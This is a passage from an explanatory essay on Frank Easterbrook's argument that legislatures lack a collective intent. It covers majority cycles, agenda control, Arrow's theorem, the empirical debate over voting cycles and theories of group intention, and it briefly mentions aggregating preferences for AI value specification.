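# Easterbrook's Argument That Legislatures Have No Collective Intent, and What It Means for Specifying Human Values for AI

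## What Easterbrook argued and how judges have used it

Judges in the United States have long said that, when a statute is unclear, they look for the intent of the legislature. Legislative intent is what a legislature as a body meant a statute to do, as distinct from what the statute says. In a 1983 article, "Statutes' Domains", the law professor Frank Easterbrook argued that a legislature has no such intent for judges to discover, because its members' aims often conflict and voting on a statute does not merge them into one. Easterbrook was then teaching at the University of Chicago. He was confirmed to the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit in April 1985, according to a profile on the legal blog How Appealing, and has pressed the argument from the bench and in print ever since. Researchers who want an AI system to act on the values of a whole population face a related difficulty,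 because they too must turn many people's preferences into a single specification.

The two main American schools of statutory interpretation, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) describes them, agree that Congress makes the law and courts only interpret it, but they disagree about how to do so faithfully. Purposivists want courts to prefer the reading that advances the statute's purpose. Textualists, including Easterbrook, want judges to apply the enacted words as a reasonable reader would understand them, rather than look for the lawmakers' intent. Doubts about intent are much older than 1983. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1899 that judges ask "only what the statute means", a line that lawyers still quote widely, according to Lawrence Solan. Solan also describes the objections to legislative history, the committee reports and floor debates behind a statute. Opponents call it undemocratic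 because nobody enacted it, unreliable because it conflicts and lobbyists or staff may have planted it, and incoherent because it does not represent the views of all the members.

Easterbrook supported the charge that legislative intent is incoherent with theory from two fields that few lawyers then read, social choice and public choice. Social choice theory is the formal study of how individual preferences can be combined into a group choice or ranking. Public choice theory uses economic reasoning to explain how legislators, voters and interest groups behave. According to Strauss (2010), in *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, Easterbrook's article is now widely regarded as a foundation of both the public choice and the textualist approaches to statutes.

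Imaginative reconstruction is the practice most vulnerable to the argument. A judge using it decides a case the statute does not cover by asking what the enacting legislature would have said about it. The idea dates back at least to Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries*. Its best-known modern defender is Richard Posner, who taught at Chicago and sat on the same appeals court as Easterbrook. *Judges as Honest Agents* (Easterbrook, 2010) retells Posner's analogy to a garbled order. A boss tells a secretary to cancel today's lunch with X when the calendar shows a lunch with Y, or a platoon leader hears "Go" and then static. A good subordinate works out what the superior wanted instead of obeying literally or doing nothing, and Posner urged judges to treat a gap in a statute the same way. But the analogy relies on a single superior with a single intention, and Easterbrook argues that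 a legislature has no collective intent.

### A majority cycle

Three legislators could rank three options in different orders. Legislator 1 ranks them A, B, C. Legislator 2 ranks them B, C, A, and legislator 3 ranks them C, A, B. Legislators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, legislators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and legislators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a circle, so the pattern is called a majority cycle. If the legislature votes on two options at a time, with the winner facing the third, somebody has to choose which pair comes first.

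| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Whichever option enters last wins, so whoever decides which proposals the members vote on, and in what order, determines the outcome. This power, called agenda control, works without any member changing their mind.

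Now suppose that this legislature passed a statute on a neighbouring subject and never voted on A, B and C. A case depends on the choice among them, and a judge asks what the legislature would have done. Even if the judge had every member's complete and honest ranking, which is far more than any real judge will have, the rankings would not settle the question. The judge would also need to know who would have set the agenda and what order of votes that person would have chosen.

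The judge also could not assume that members would always vote for the option they prefer. Suppose the agenda sets A against B first. Legislator 1 can see that A would win that round and then lose to C, the option legislator 1 likes least. If legislator 1 votes for B in the first round, despite preferring A, B becomes the final result. So to work out the outcome, the judge would need to know which members vote strategically as well as the order of voting.

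A year before "Statutes' Domains", Easterbrook (1982) described a cycle of this kind on the Supreme Court. In *Ways of Criticizing the Court*, he imagined nine Justices split equally into three camps over the constitutional clause that forbids an establishment of religion. One camp reads it as a ban on all public aid to religion, another as a demand for neutrality between religious and other associations, and the third as a call for balancing case by case. If the camps' second choices differ in a certain way, majority votes cycle among the three readings. Following precedent makes the problem worse, because a reading that loses in an early case is ruled out, and the surviving rule then depends on which arguments the lawyers happened to bring first.

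The example drew on Arrow's theorem, the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets a short list of conditions for every possible set of individual rankings. Easterbrook concluded that critics may fairly demand consistency from each Justice but not from the Court as an institution. Ginsburg (2002), in *Ways of Criticizing Public Choice*, calls the article a classic application of public choice to law. In a footnote, Easterbrook extended the point to lawmakers, writing that the drafters of a provision, as a group, "may have no consistent intent", though their text may still have a structure that a court can follow.

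### The argument of 1983

"Statutes' Domains" starts from the question of when a court construes a statute and when it should, in words Strauss quotes from the article, "hold it inapplicable instead." The choice determines which law governs afterwards, though it may not matter to the litigant who loses. Suppose a statute sets safety rules for motorboats and someone is hurt in a kayak. If the court construes the statute, it will find some rule about kayaks in it, perhaps that they need no safety equipment. If it holds the statute inapplicable, it will decide the case under the ordinary law of negligence.

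Easterbrook argues that when a statute's words do not cover a case, a court has no basis for supplying what the legislature left out. One reason is agenda control, and another is vote trading. A member who cares little about farm credit and a great deal about dams will support a colleague's farm bill in return for help with the dams, so the vote on the farm bill does not reveal what its supporters thought about farm credit. Easterbrook's 2010 article gives the Civil Rights Act of 1991 as a real example. Some of its provisions undid Supreme Court rulings that had favoured employers, others undid rulings that had favoured plaintiffs, and the act also capped damages. On Easterbrook's account, the provisions for workers could not have passed without the provisions for employers. The bargain existed to avoid separate votes on these issues, so the act's passage does not show what Congress wanted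 on any one of them alone.

If statutes are bargains, a judge cannot extend them by appealing to their purpose. Easterbrook put this most bluntly in a later restatement, a talk printed in 1994. *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation* (Easterbrook 1993) lists eight propositions that he said he would "simply assert" because he lacked time to defend them. One is "Laws lack spirit". His example is a statute that bans some conduct but gives private citizens no right to sue over it. A court might add that right, reasoning that the statute's purpose is enforcement and that more lawsuits would improve it. But one group may have let the ban pass only because enforcement would be weak. The court would then be giving the ban's supporters something they had bargained away.

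In another of the propositions, Easterbrook grants that Congress sometimes names an end and leaves the means to others. He objects to judges who take a statute that names only means, infer an end from it, and enforce that end.

The first proposition on the list, "Intent is empty", combines a point about mixed motives with a stronger one about voting cycles. Easterbrook observes that legislators' motives are a mix of public spirit, ambition and favours to contributors, and he calls intent "elusive for a natural person, fictive for a collective body", referring to the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. Mixed motives alone prove rather little, because members can vote for a bridge for different reasons and all still intend that it be built. A voting cycle is more damaging, because the members disagree about what to build, and nothing resolves their disagreement except the procedure that happened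 to end it.

Easterbrook's next argument is about time. Members of Congress serve for two years or six and then face the voters, and Easterbrook holds that the Constitution deliberately uses the scarcity of legislative time to limit how much law a Congress can make. A judge who decides a new question by what an expired Congress would have wanted in effect extends its term. Easterbrook also distrusts the answer, because the judge invents both it and the question. This second objection concerns evidence, since it claims that judges will guess badly. The first is that an expired Congress has no authority to legislate through judges, and it would hold even if they guessed perfectly.

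Under the resulting rule, a court applies a statute where the enacted words cover the case. Where they do not, it asks whether the statute delegates lawmaking to judges. The standard example of such a delegation is the Sherman Act of 1890, the basic American antitrust law. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, lawyers generally treat the act as authorizing courts to work out for themselves what counts as a "restraint of trade". If the statute neither covers the case nor delegates, the court looks to another source of rules. The 1993 talk lists administrative agencies, the common law and private decision.

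Easterbrook objects that a judge who fills gaps in a statute favours some members of the winning coalition over others, but a judge who declines to fill them favours whoever does well under the older law. If the legislature's preferences cycle, they don't support the older law either. So the social choice argument shows that the legislature's answer is missing, but not what a judge should do next. Easterbrook recognised this in the 1982 footnote, where he criticised scholars who argued that judges have more freedom because the intent of the Constitution's framers is unknowable. He answered that trouble in combining preferences no more empowers judges than it empowers the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the same logic, it does not confine judges either, so Easterbrook needs a premise about who may make law in order to confine them.

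### Where Congress's wish is plain

The premise comes from the US Constitution. A bill becomes law when both houses pass the same text and the President signs it, or when two thirds of each house override a veto. Nobody votes on intentions. This constitutional argument appears beside the social choice argument in nearly everything Easterbrook has written on statutes, and the two are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. If all the members of Congress agreed on a point but never put it into a bill, they would have as good a claim to a common intent as any group, and the point still would not be law. If a country's constitution made committee reports binding, judges there would have to follow them, even though it would still be doubtful whether a report represented the views of the whole assembly.

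*Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, comes close to an example of a unanimous Congress. By Easterbrook's account, Congress imposed price controls on oil, saw them fail, and repealed them. Members of both parties called for the market to take over, and committee reports were to the same effect. Puerto Rico then introduced price controls. A federal appeals court ruled unanimously that these were invalid because they conflicted with Congress's preference for the market, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Easterbrook cites it as a case where "we know intent perfectly". Congress wanted free prices, but it had enacted no law that required the states or Puerto Rico to allow them.

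In *In re Sinclair* (1989), Easterbrook's own court had to decide whether people with pending bankruptcy cases could convert them to a new chapter that Congress had added to the bankruptcy code. The text of the bill prohibited this, but the conference report, in which negotiators from the House and Senate explain the version they have agreed on, allowed it and described in detail when. Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, later guessed that somebody had sent the President the wrong document in the rush at the end of the session. The court followed the bill because only the bill had gone through the constitutional process. It did not need to deny that Congress had an intent, and it would have reached the same result even if every member of both houses had sworn that the report was right.

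In his 1993 talk, Easterbrook explains why he can rule this way and still occasionally open a committee report. He accepts "legislative intent" when it means the context that helps a reader understand the words, but rejects it when it means the real law, for which the words are only evidence. For example, a pension statute had a special rule for funds whose members were "substantially all" truckers, and only the legislative history could help a judge decide whether that meant two thirds, three quarters or four fifths. This is a sizeable concession, because if the record of the debates can show which fraction the phrase stood for, then on some questions legislators do seem to have shared an understanding that a judge can find.

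The constitutional part of Easterbrook's argument accounts for most of its success in the courts. In *American Hospital Association v. NLRB* (1991), a congressional committee had warned the labour board in a report against letting bargaining units multiply in hospitals. A unanimous Supreme Court read the warning as notice that Congress might legislate later, and gave it no legal force. Justice Stevens, whom Easterbrook counted among the Justices most devoted to legislative history, wrote the opinion. The same year, in *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey*, winning plaintiffs asked for their expert witnesses' fees under a civil rights statute that mentioned only attorneys' fees. More recent statutes covered both, and the plaintiffs were confident that Congress would have covered both here if it had thought of it. The Court called that kind of reasoning a usurpation, but it did not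 call the will of Congress a fiction. It made the constitutional argument while keeping the older language of intent, saying that it looked to "a will expressed and fixed in a particular enactment".

Easterbrook also offers evidence that judges are bad at reconstructing what a legislature wanted. In 1977 the Supreme Court held in *Illinois Brick* that only direct purchasers may sue under the antitrust laws, and Justice Brennan predicted in dissent that Congress would soon overturn the ruling. Easterbrook noted thirty-three years later that it had not. The example is evidence that judges forecast legislation badly, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudge what most members want, since a bill with majority support can fail if it never reaches the agenda, as Easterbrook's own theory implies.

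*Logan v. United States* (2006), another of his opinions, looks like a cleaner test. Federal law lengthens some sentences for people with earlier convictions, but ignores a conviction if the state has since restored the offender's civil rights. Wisconsin does not take civil rights away for misdemeanours, so it has none to restore, and a lesser offender could get a longer federal sentence than a more serious one. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, had faced the same problem, asked what a sensible Congress would have done, and ruled for the defendant. Easterbrook's court refused to ask that question. The Supreme Court affirmed, finding the statute's meaning obvious. Easterbrook then pointed to a neighbouring section on domestic violence, in which Congress had addressed the point directly and decided it against the First Circuit's guess. But Congress wrote that section in 1996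 and the clause at issue in *Logan* in 1986. On Easterbrook's account of limited terms, the later Congress's choice cannot show what the earlier one would have done.

Courts still use the word "intent." An encyclopedia entry, *Legislative Intent*, describes judges who say they are seeking the legislature's intention when they have only the text, and who give weight to committee reports that few members are likely to have read. In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, Doerfler (2017) reports that courts and scholars generally accept that legislative intent is a fiction, but argues that they are confused about why.

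Judges who focus on the text also still disagree. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Justices had to decide whether the phrase "involving a minor or ward" at the end of a list of sexual offences applied to the whole list or only to its last item. Justices on both sides tried to work out what the words meant, but they disagreed about what the context showed and reached opposite results. In *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation*, Easterbrook (2017) thought neither side could be called wrong.

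### The median legislator

One remark in that 2017 essay fits poorly with Easterbrook's 1983 argument. He writes that the Justices concede that intent is empty and that meaning is objective, if only because nobody can look into the heads of the median legislators, who are usually silent, "even though it is the median voter whose views ought to matter". The sentence reports the Justices' view, but its last clause reads like his own.

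A median exists only where the options lie along a scale and each member likes them less the further they are from that member's favourite. If legislator 3 in the cycle above ranked the options C, B, A instead of C, A, B, then A, B and C would lie along a scale, like low, medium and high fines. Legislator 2, whose favourite is B, would be the median. B would beat A with the votes of legislators 2 and 3, and C with the votes of legislators 1 and 2, so it would win whatever voting order the agenda-setter chose. A judge who learned these rankings would know what the legislature would have chosen if its members voted according to their true preferences. The original rankings fit no such scale, because whichever option goes in the middle, one of the three legislators ranks it last.

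So if the median legislator's views are the ones that should matter, the trouble with legislative intent is that judges cannot discover it, a problem that better evidence could in principle solve. In 1983 Easterbrook went further and argued that on many questions there is no collective intent to discover. He cannot make both arguments about the same question, though he can make them about different ones. A median may well exist for what fraction counts as "substantially all", because the possible answers fall on a single scale, unlike the답answers to whether a statute should include a private right to sue, at what level of damages and in exchange for what. Easterbrook calls law a "multidimensional vector" in the same paragraph of the essay that mentions the median, and in the 1982 article he had warned that rankings become harder to line up as a choice gains dimensions. Even on a single scale,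 the House and the Senate each have a median member, and the two may disagree.

Whether legislatures have a collective intent matters little to Easterbrook as a judge, because in the next paragraph of the essay he calls intents "irrelevant even if discernable", on the constitutional ground that Congress enacts texts. That ground applies only to the United States and to bodies with similar rules for making law, whereas the claim that a group's preferences may contain no answer would, if sound, apply to any group. That claim depends on how often those preferences fail to line up.

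## What Arrow's theorem does and does not show about legislatures

A group has to adopt a rule for combining its members' rankings before it knows what they will prefer, so Arrow required the rule to cope with many preference profiles. A preference profile is a list of every member's ranking of the options. In the standard version of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives in full, the rule has to meet five conditions. For a legislature choosing among loans, crop insurance and price supports as ways of helping farmers, they are:

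- Unrestricted domain: the rule must produce a result for every possible profile, however the members rank the three schemes.
- A complete and transitive group ranking: the rule must compare every pair of schemes, with ties allowed, and if it places loans at least as high as insurance, and insurance at least as high as price supports, it must place loans at least as high as price supports.
- The Pareto condition: if every member strictly prefers insurance to price supports, the group ranking must put insurance higher.
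- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of loans against insurance must depend only on how members rank those two, so it cannot change because some members have gone off price supports.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no member whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the other members want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when two or more members rank three or more options. Majority voting on pairs meets the last three, but in the three-legislator cycle it fails to produce a transitive ranking. The Borda count, a points system, avoids cycles but fails a different condition. With three options, each member gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the cycle, where the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, every option gets three points. If legislator 1 changes their ranking from ABC to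 BAC, B has four points, C has three and A has two, so A falls behind C even though no member has changed how they rank A against C.

Some lawyers think legislatures can do without independence. Collazo (2008), in *Applying the Rule of Law Subjectively*, argues that the theorem therefore does not rule out legislative intent, since a political body may draw arbitrary lines and has no duty to follow a consistent procedure. That seems right about making laws, but it doesn't help a judge much. If the legislature's choice between A and C depends on where members rank B, a judge trying to reconstruct that choice has to know which other options the members would have had in mind.

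### Shepsle's oxymoron

Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It': Legislative Intent as Oxymoron" uses Arrow's theorem to argue against legislative intent. Shepsle argued that majority rule cannot guarantee coherent choices. Once members' preferences show "a modicum of diversity", majority preferences may cycle among the options, and often no option will be collectively best. He concluded that the term "legislative intent" contradicts itself.

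In *Lost in Translation* (2005), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins object to the word "often". Arrow proved that, for every rule, at least one profile breaks the conditions. The proof does not show how many profiles do so, or whether real legislators ever hold such preferences. In one logically possible profile, every member's favourite policy is the one that subjects them to the worst torture they can imagine. The objection is correct, and it defeats the claim that the theorem alone makes legislative intent meaningless.

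But Lupia and McCubbins go further than the mathematics allows. They write that a rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions on at most N−1 of the N possible profiles, and that with hundreds of legislators and dozens of options the theorem permits success on all but one. "At most N−1" is an upper bound, and it does not follow that any rule reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some versions of the theorem assume less than an unrestricted domain. One requires only that, for any three options, the members might rank them in any combination of ways. When there are four or more options, removing one profile leaves this requirement intact, because another profile has the same rankings of those three and differs only in where someone puts a fourth. So with dozens of options, no rule works on all profiles but one, and a legislature escapes the theorem only if whole patterns of disagreement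 never arise among its members.

Counting profiles one at a time is also a little misleading, because a rule cannot satisfy or violate independence on a single profile. Independence compares the group's rankings in two different profiles.

### How often majorities cycle

When three voters each strictly rank three options, about 5.6 percent of the possible combinations of rankings, or profiles, produce a majority cycle. Each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle occurs only when the voters' three rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse set, CBA, BAC and ACB. Each set can be distributed among the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle.

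This is a count of logical possibilities, not of real votes. It would predict real votes only if every ranking were equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call an impartial culture. On that assumption, cycles become more common as voters are added, and almost certain as options multiply. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, thinks the only reason to use the assumption is mathematical convenience, because quite small departures from it change the results dramatically. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, adds that this assumption makes cycles most likely, and that under any departure from it they become rarer as the number of voters grows. The second claim is too strong, because adding voters makes a cycle more likely in a population split evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. But cycles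 do become rarer when people share some view of which options are close to which, as they commonly do.

The simplest shared view is a scale that gives a legislature a median member, such as low, medium and high fines. Social choice theorists call preferences that fit such a scale single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of members have single-peaked preferences, majority voting on pairs always produces a transitive ranking of all the options, with the median member's favourite first. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because Black excludes some profiles that Arrow requires a voting rule to handle. With three members and three options, there are 216 possible profiles. In 168 of them, some option is nobody's last choice, so the rankings fit a scale with that option in the middle. The other 48 fit no scale, but only 12 of them produce a majority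 cycle.

Real voters' preferences are less orderly than those in Black's model. Grofman and Scott Feld found every possible ranking of the 1980 presidential candidates among American voters, but the combined majority ranking was transitive and matched the usual left-right order. They also studied elections in which voters had to rank the candidates. Grofman reports that every election had a candidate who would have beaten each of the others one to one, and that the majority ranking was fully transitive in two thirds of them. In the worst case, the majority ranking was not transitive for two percent of the possible sets of three candidates.

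### Cycles in Congress

Choosing among candidates differs from bargaining over farm credit, as legislators do, and the evidence from legislatures is harder to interpret. In 1982 the political scientist William Riker claimed to have found real cycles in American political history. One dates from 1846, when President Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico. Northern Democrats in the House moved an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in the new lands. Riker argued that none of three options had a stable majority: the money alone, the money with the proviso, or no money.

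Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) re-examines at length the history behind Riker's cases, with a chapter on the proviso called *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, and concludes that none of them holds up. Another of Riker's cycles came from the Constitutional Convention's debates over how to choose the executive. Mackie found that Riker had treated similar proposals as identical, so delegates who accepted one version of a plan and rejected another seemed to reverse themselves. Once Mackie separated the versions, the cycle disappeared.

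Some of this history also bears on strategic voting, which Easterbrook's argument treats as a further obstacle for judges. In 1957 the House considered a desegregation amendment to a school-aid bill. According to Mackie, Democrats who favoured desegregation said publicly that they would vote against the amendment so that the school aid would pass. A later judge who looked only at their votes would have misunderstood what they wanted, but could have learned it from their speeches.

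Mackie concludes that cycles in legislatures are "empirically undemonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that they don't occur. Levmore (2005), in *Public Choice Defended*, accepts all of Mackie's history for the sake of argument and replies that Congress is a terrible place to look for them. Two disciplined parties keep most alternatives off the floor, and members vote yes or no on one motion at a time. A vote between two options cannot cycle. To expose a cycle among three options, members would have to vote on all three pairs, and they have no reason to do that once a bill has passed.

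Levmore also argues that whether a cycle exists depends on which options people count. Suppose a majority would rather give a billion dollars of foreign aid to Egypt than to Greece or Turkey. An opponent can try to split that majority by proposing that Egypt must spend the money in the United States, or that it get $1.2 billion instead. Levmore thinks that someone can eventually break up almost any winning coalition in this way. Mackie regards a cycle among such similar options as harmless, but Levmore answers that $200 million matters a lot to those whose programme goes unfunded. Levmore's argument is stronger for statutory interpretation, because lawsuits often depend on details. A judge may know that Congress wanted to help Egypt and still have to decide a case about the spending condition.

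### Stability from procedure

Legislatures seem stable, which is puzzling if majority votes can cycle. Richard McKelvey deepened the puzzle in 1976 by studying majority voting on policies that differ along more than one dimension, where there is usually no equivalent of the median member's favourite. He proved that when no policy can beat all others, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that every member likes less than the starting point. Lupia and McCubbins work through an example in which the existing policy is two units from each of three members' ideals. After three majority votes, the group has adopted a policy about four units or more from every member's ideal.

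Shepsle had offered an answer in 1979 and developed it with Barry Weingast in 1981. Real legislatures have rules about who may propose what. Committees control bills in their areas, and other rules limit amendments. A policy can therefore be stable because no permitted proposal would beat it, even though some forbidden one would. Shepsle and Weingast called this a structure-induced equilibrium.

In the three-legislator cycle, let B be the existing law, and suppose no bill reaches the floor without the approval of one legislator, who acts as the committee. Legislators 1 and 3 would both vote to replace B with A. If legislator 2 is the committee, legislator 2 blocks any bill, because B is legislator 2's favourite, and B survives. If legislator 1 is the committee, A reaches the floor and passes. Legislators 2 and 3 would then vote to replace A with C, but legislator 1 likes C least and blocks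 it. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on who controls the committee. Shepsle's claims that Congress is stable (1981) and that it has no collective intent (1992) are therefore consistent, since a procedure can settle the outcome where the members' preferences don't. A judge may sometimes know the procedure well enough to predict what a legislature would have done, but the prediction would not show that a majority preferred that result to the alternatives.

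Riker objected that legislatures choose their own rules by voting, and the losers will want to change them, so the instability should reappear in the choice of rules. Lupia and McCubbins accept the point and look for causes of stability that no vote can remove. The legislators in McKelvey's model know exactly what each policy will do and can vote again without any time or effort. Real legislators have limited time and attention and cannot be sure that a new policy will work. Easterbrook made a similar complaint in 1992, writing that this literature "needs a theory of scarcity".

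The first change they make to the model is to make it costly for members to change policy but not to keep the existing law. Each member's ideal policy is a point on a plane, at the center of a circle that passes through the existing law. The member prefers any policy inside the circle to that law, so with three members, a proposal can win wherever two circles overlap. Costs shrink the circles, because a proposal must now be enough of an improvement to justify the effort. In one of their examples, the overlap shrinks as costs rise until it disappears and nothing can beat the existing law. In their version of McKelvey's problem, modest costs of putting a policy into effect stop the whole sequence at the first vote.

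Uncertainty can have the same effect. If all three legislators in the cycle are unsure what A would do, and dislike risk enough to rank it last, their rankings become BCA, BCA and CBA, and B beats both of the others. But this depends on everyone being unsure about the same option. Suppose the rankings are initially ABC, ABC and BCA, so that A beats both of the others. If the first legislator distrusts C, the second distrusts A and the third distrusts B, and each moves the distrusted option to the bottom, the rankings become ABC, BCA and CAB, which is the original cycle.

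Lupia and McCubbins infer that members who stay with the existing law share at least an intention to leave things as they are. That intention gives a judge little help in filling a gap, because it doesn't show what the members would have chosen had they acted. If changing the law were hard enough, any of A, B and C would be stable if it were already law. If anything, the intention supports Easterbrook's view that judges should leave an uncovered case to the law that already governs it.

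Defenders of legislative intent can find more useful support in work since 2004 on the uncovered set, which Mackie describes. This set consists of the options that can defeat any rival in one vote or two. When policies vary along two dimensions, it is typically a small region near the centre of the members' views, and in a group of voting experiments it contained 93 percent of the outcomes. It tends to be larger in a polarised two-party body such as Congress. A judge who knew the set could rule out extreme readings of what the legislature would have done, but would have no basis for choosing among the readings inside it. In the three-legislator cycle, all three options are in the set, so the judge could not rule out any of them.

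### When rarity matters

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that the frequency of cycles is relevant to some uses of the theorem and irrelevant to others. If cycles are rare, there is less reason to fear that voting will cause chaos. But their frequency doesn't affect Ingham's own argument, which is against the principle that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. Ingham imagines an election with honest candidates, well-informed voters and no fraud, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If "the people" means a majority, no result of this election could be legitimate under the principle. Ingham takes that as a reason to reject the principle, however improbable the election, just as philosophers test ethical principles on improbable cases such as runaway trolleys.

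Requiring a larger majority raises the number of candidates needed for a cycle but doesn't rule cycles out. If the people count as preferring one candidate to another only when three quarters of voters do, four candidates are enough. Four equal groups of voters with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC produce three-quarters majorities for A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A.

If defenders of legislative intent defined it as the option a majority prefers to every other and insisted that judges always decide by it, a single possible cycle in majority preferences would refute them. Most defenders don't need to claim that much. They can hold that a legislature has an intent on some questions and none on others. Ingham considers a similar weaker claim for the populist and finds that it fails, because when the people have no will, every possible result still violates the populist's principle.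 But a judge who finds no intent can decide the case on other grounds, so for a judge it matters a great deal how often intent is missing.

Arrow's theorem does not support Shepsle's claim that legislative intent is an oxymoron. A contradiction in terms would have no instances, but a majority's favourite exists in 204 of the 216 profiles, if we set aside the difference between preferring something and intending it. Easterbrook's objection to imaginative reconstruction needs only the weaker claim that the members' preferences would not have settled the answer to many open questions. Research on voting makes that unlikely for questions with a natural scale, such as the size of a fine, but leaves it open for bundles of provisions. The recorded votes rarely help a judge tell whether preferences settled a question, because a bill that beat every alternative can pass by the same margin as one that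 was merely the last option left in a cycle.

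## Whether a legislature can have an intention of its own

Arrow's theorem is about preferences, and people often intend to do something other than what they would prefer. Someone who has promised to help a friend move on Saturday may prefer to go to the beach and still intend to help. Nevin Johnson, writing in volume 47 of the *Campbell Law Review*, uses this distinction against the claim that majority cycles make legislative intent incoherent. In Johnson's view, it is a mistake to treat a cycle in what members prefer as a cycle in what they intend. Defenders of legislative intent have usually replied that cycles are rare or do little harm, and Johnson thinks they have missed this more basic mistake. Suppose the agenda in the three-legislator cycle leads to C. Legislators 1 and 2 would still rather have B, but the legislature has settled on C and officials can start carrying it out.

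Johnson also thinks that these defenders dismissed Arrow too quickly. The theorem does damage the most popular tests of what a legislature would have decided, including imaginative reconstruction. If the members never took up a question, they formed no intention about it, so a judge has only their preferences to work from, and those may cycle. Johnson concludes that such tests need to be redesigned and that this is possible.

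A redesigned test should give a result that doesn't depend on an imaginary order of votes. The judge could accept an answer only if a majority would have preferred it to each alternative, and otherwise treat the legislature as having no answer. Or the judge could start from something the legislature did settle and ask what carrying it out requires. If Congress voted to build a dam and forgot the access road, the judge doesn't have to guess how members would have ranked roads. The second approach doesn't help with the kayak, because officials can enforce safety rules for motorboats whatever the rule for kayaks is.

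Intentions can also be hard to combine. In *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, Tan (2024) defends the view that a legislature intends whatever a large enough share of its members, such as a majority, intend. Suppose three legislators are considering a dam, a road, and a budget limit that would allow only one of the two projects.

| | Build the dam | Build the road | Keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
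| Legislator 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legislator 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legislator 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each legislator has a workable plan, but the majority's three intentions cannot all be carried out. Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, cites work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on avoiding this problem by taking the questions in sequence and letting earlier answers constrain later ones. The result is consistent, but deciding on the dam and the road first rules out the limit, and deciding on the dam and the limit first rules out the road. So if a group's intention is just a count of its members' intentions, agenda control matters for intentions too. Tan observes that writers on the subject usually assume without argument that such a count gives the group's own intent. Most philosophers who believe in group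 intention reject counting altogether.

### Seven questions about one legislator

In 1930 the legal scholar Max Radin argued that several hundred legislators would almost never have the same disputed case in mind. James Landis replied that "intent" can mean either the meaning lawmakers intended or their purpose, and that the record of proceedings often reveals the intended meaning. The philosopher Gerald MacCallum reviewed the dispute in his 1966 article *Legislative Intent* and noticed that Radin's followers had stopped talking about intent but still talked freely about the "purposes" of statutes, without explaining why Radin's argument did not apply to purposes as well.

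To set the problem of numbers aside, MacCallum imagined a legislature with only one member. Asking about that legislator's intent could still mean asking any of seven things:

1. Did the legislator mean to enact a statute, or do it by accident?
2. Was this the document they thought they were endorsing?
3. Are these the words they thought it contained?
4. Do the words mean what they thought?
5. How did they intend the words to be understood?
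6. What did they intend the statute to achieve?
7. What did they intend it to do for their own career?

Lawyers often confuse how the legislator wanted the words understood with what the statute was for. MacCallum points out that a legislator picks words by predicting how judges and officials will read them, so readers must be able to understand most of the words without first knowing the purpose. A statute can then fail because people misread it, or because it doesn't achieve its purpose even when people read it as the legislator expected and obey it. A judge who always adopts the reading that best serves the purpose will hide the second kind of failure by giving the words a meaning the legislator never expected. Purposive interpretation has this problem even when an absolute monarch is the only legislator.

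Almost nobody denies that the members of a real legislature mean to enact a statute. The disagreement is about whether they can jointly intend its words to be understood in a certain way, or intend it to achieve a certain end.

### Leaving the details to a committee

Radin's argument assumes that a legislature has an intent only if its members share it. Solan (2005), in *Private Language, Public Laws*, denies this, relying largely on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. People routinely credit a group with the intent of a few of its members, if the group agreed in advance on the role those few would play. If Congress leaves the details of a bill to a committee, the committee's understanding of those details can count as Congress's, even if most members never thought about them. A judge may then use a committee report as evidence of what the words mean, but not a passing remark by a member who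 was given no such role.

Solan also draws on psychological research showing that people tend to perceive groups as if they were individuals with minds, especially groups that deliberate before deciding. That helps explain why judges keep using the word "intent", but people could perceive a mind in Congress even if it had none.

Doerfler agrees that nobody needs to add up the members' intentions. A corporation can intend to settle a lawsuit because its general counsel does, even if everyone else in the company has never heard of the suit. But the general counsel's intention counts as the corporation's only because the people in the corporation share an intention to let the general counsel run its legal strategy. Doerfler argues that members of Congress share no intention to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as authoritative. Congress also has no way of reconciling the intentions of the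 committee's drafters with those of the people who wrote later amendments.

Solan and Doerfler therefore disagree mainly about the factual question of whether members of Congress have authorised a few colleagues to settle what a bill means. Members rely on committees to write bills, but a member can let a committee choose the words without agreeing to accept its account of what they mean.

### What congressional drafters reported

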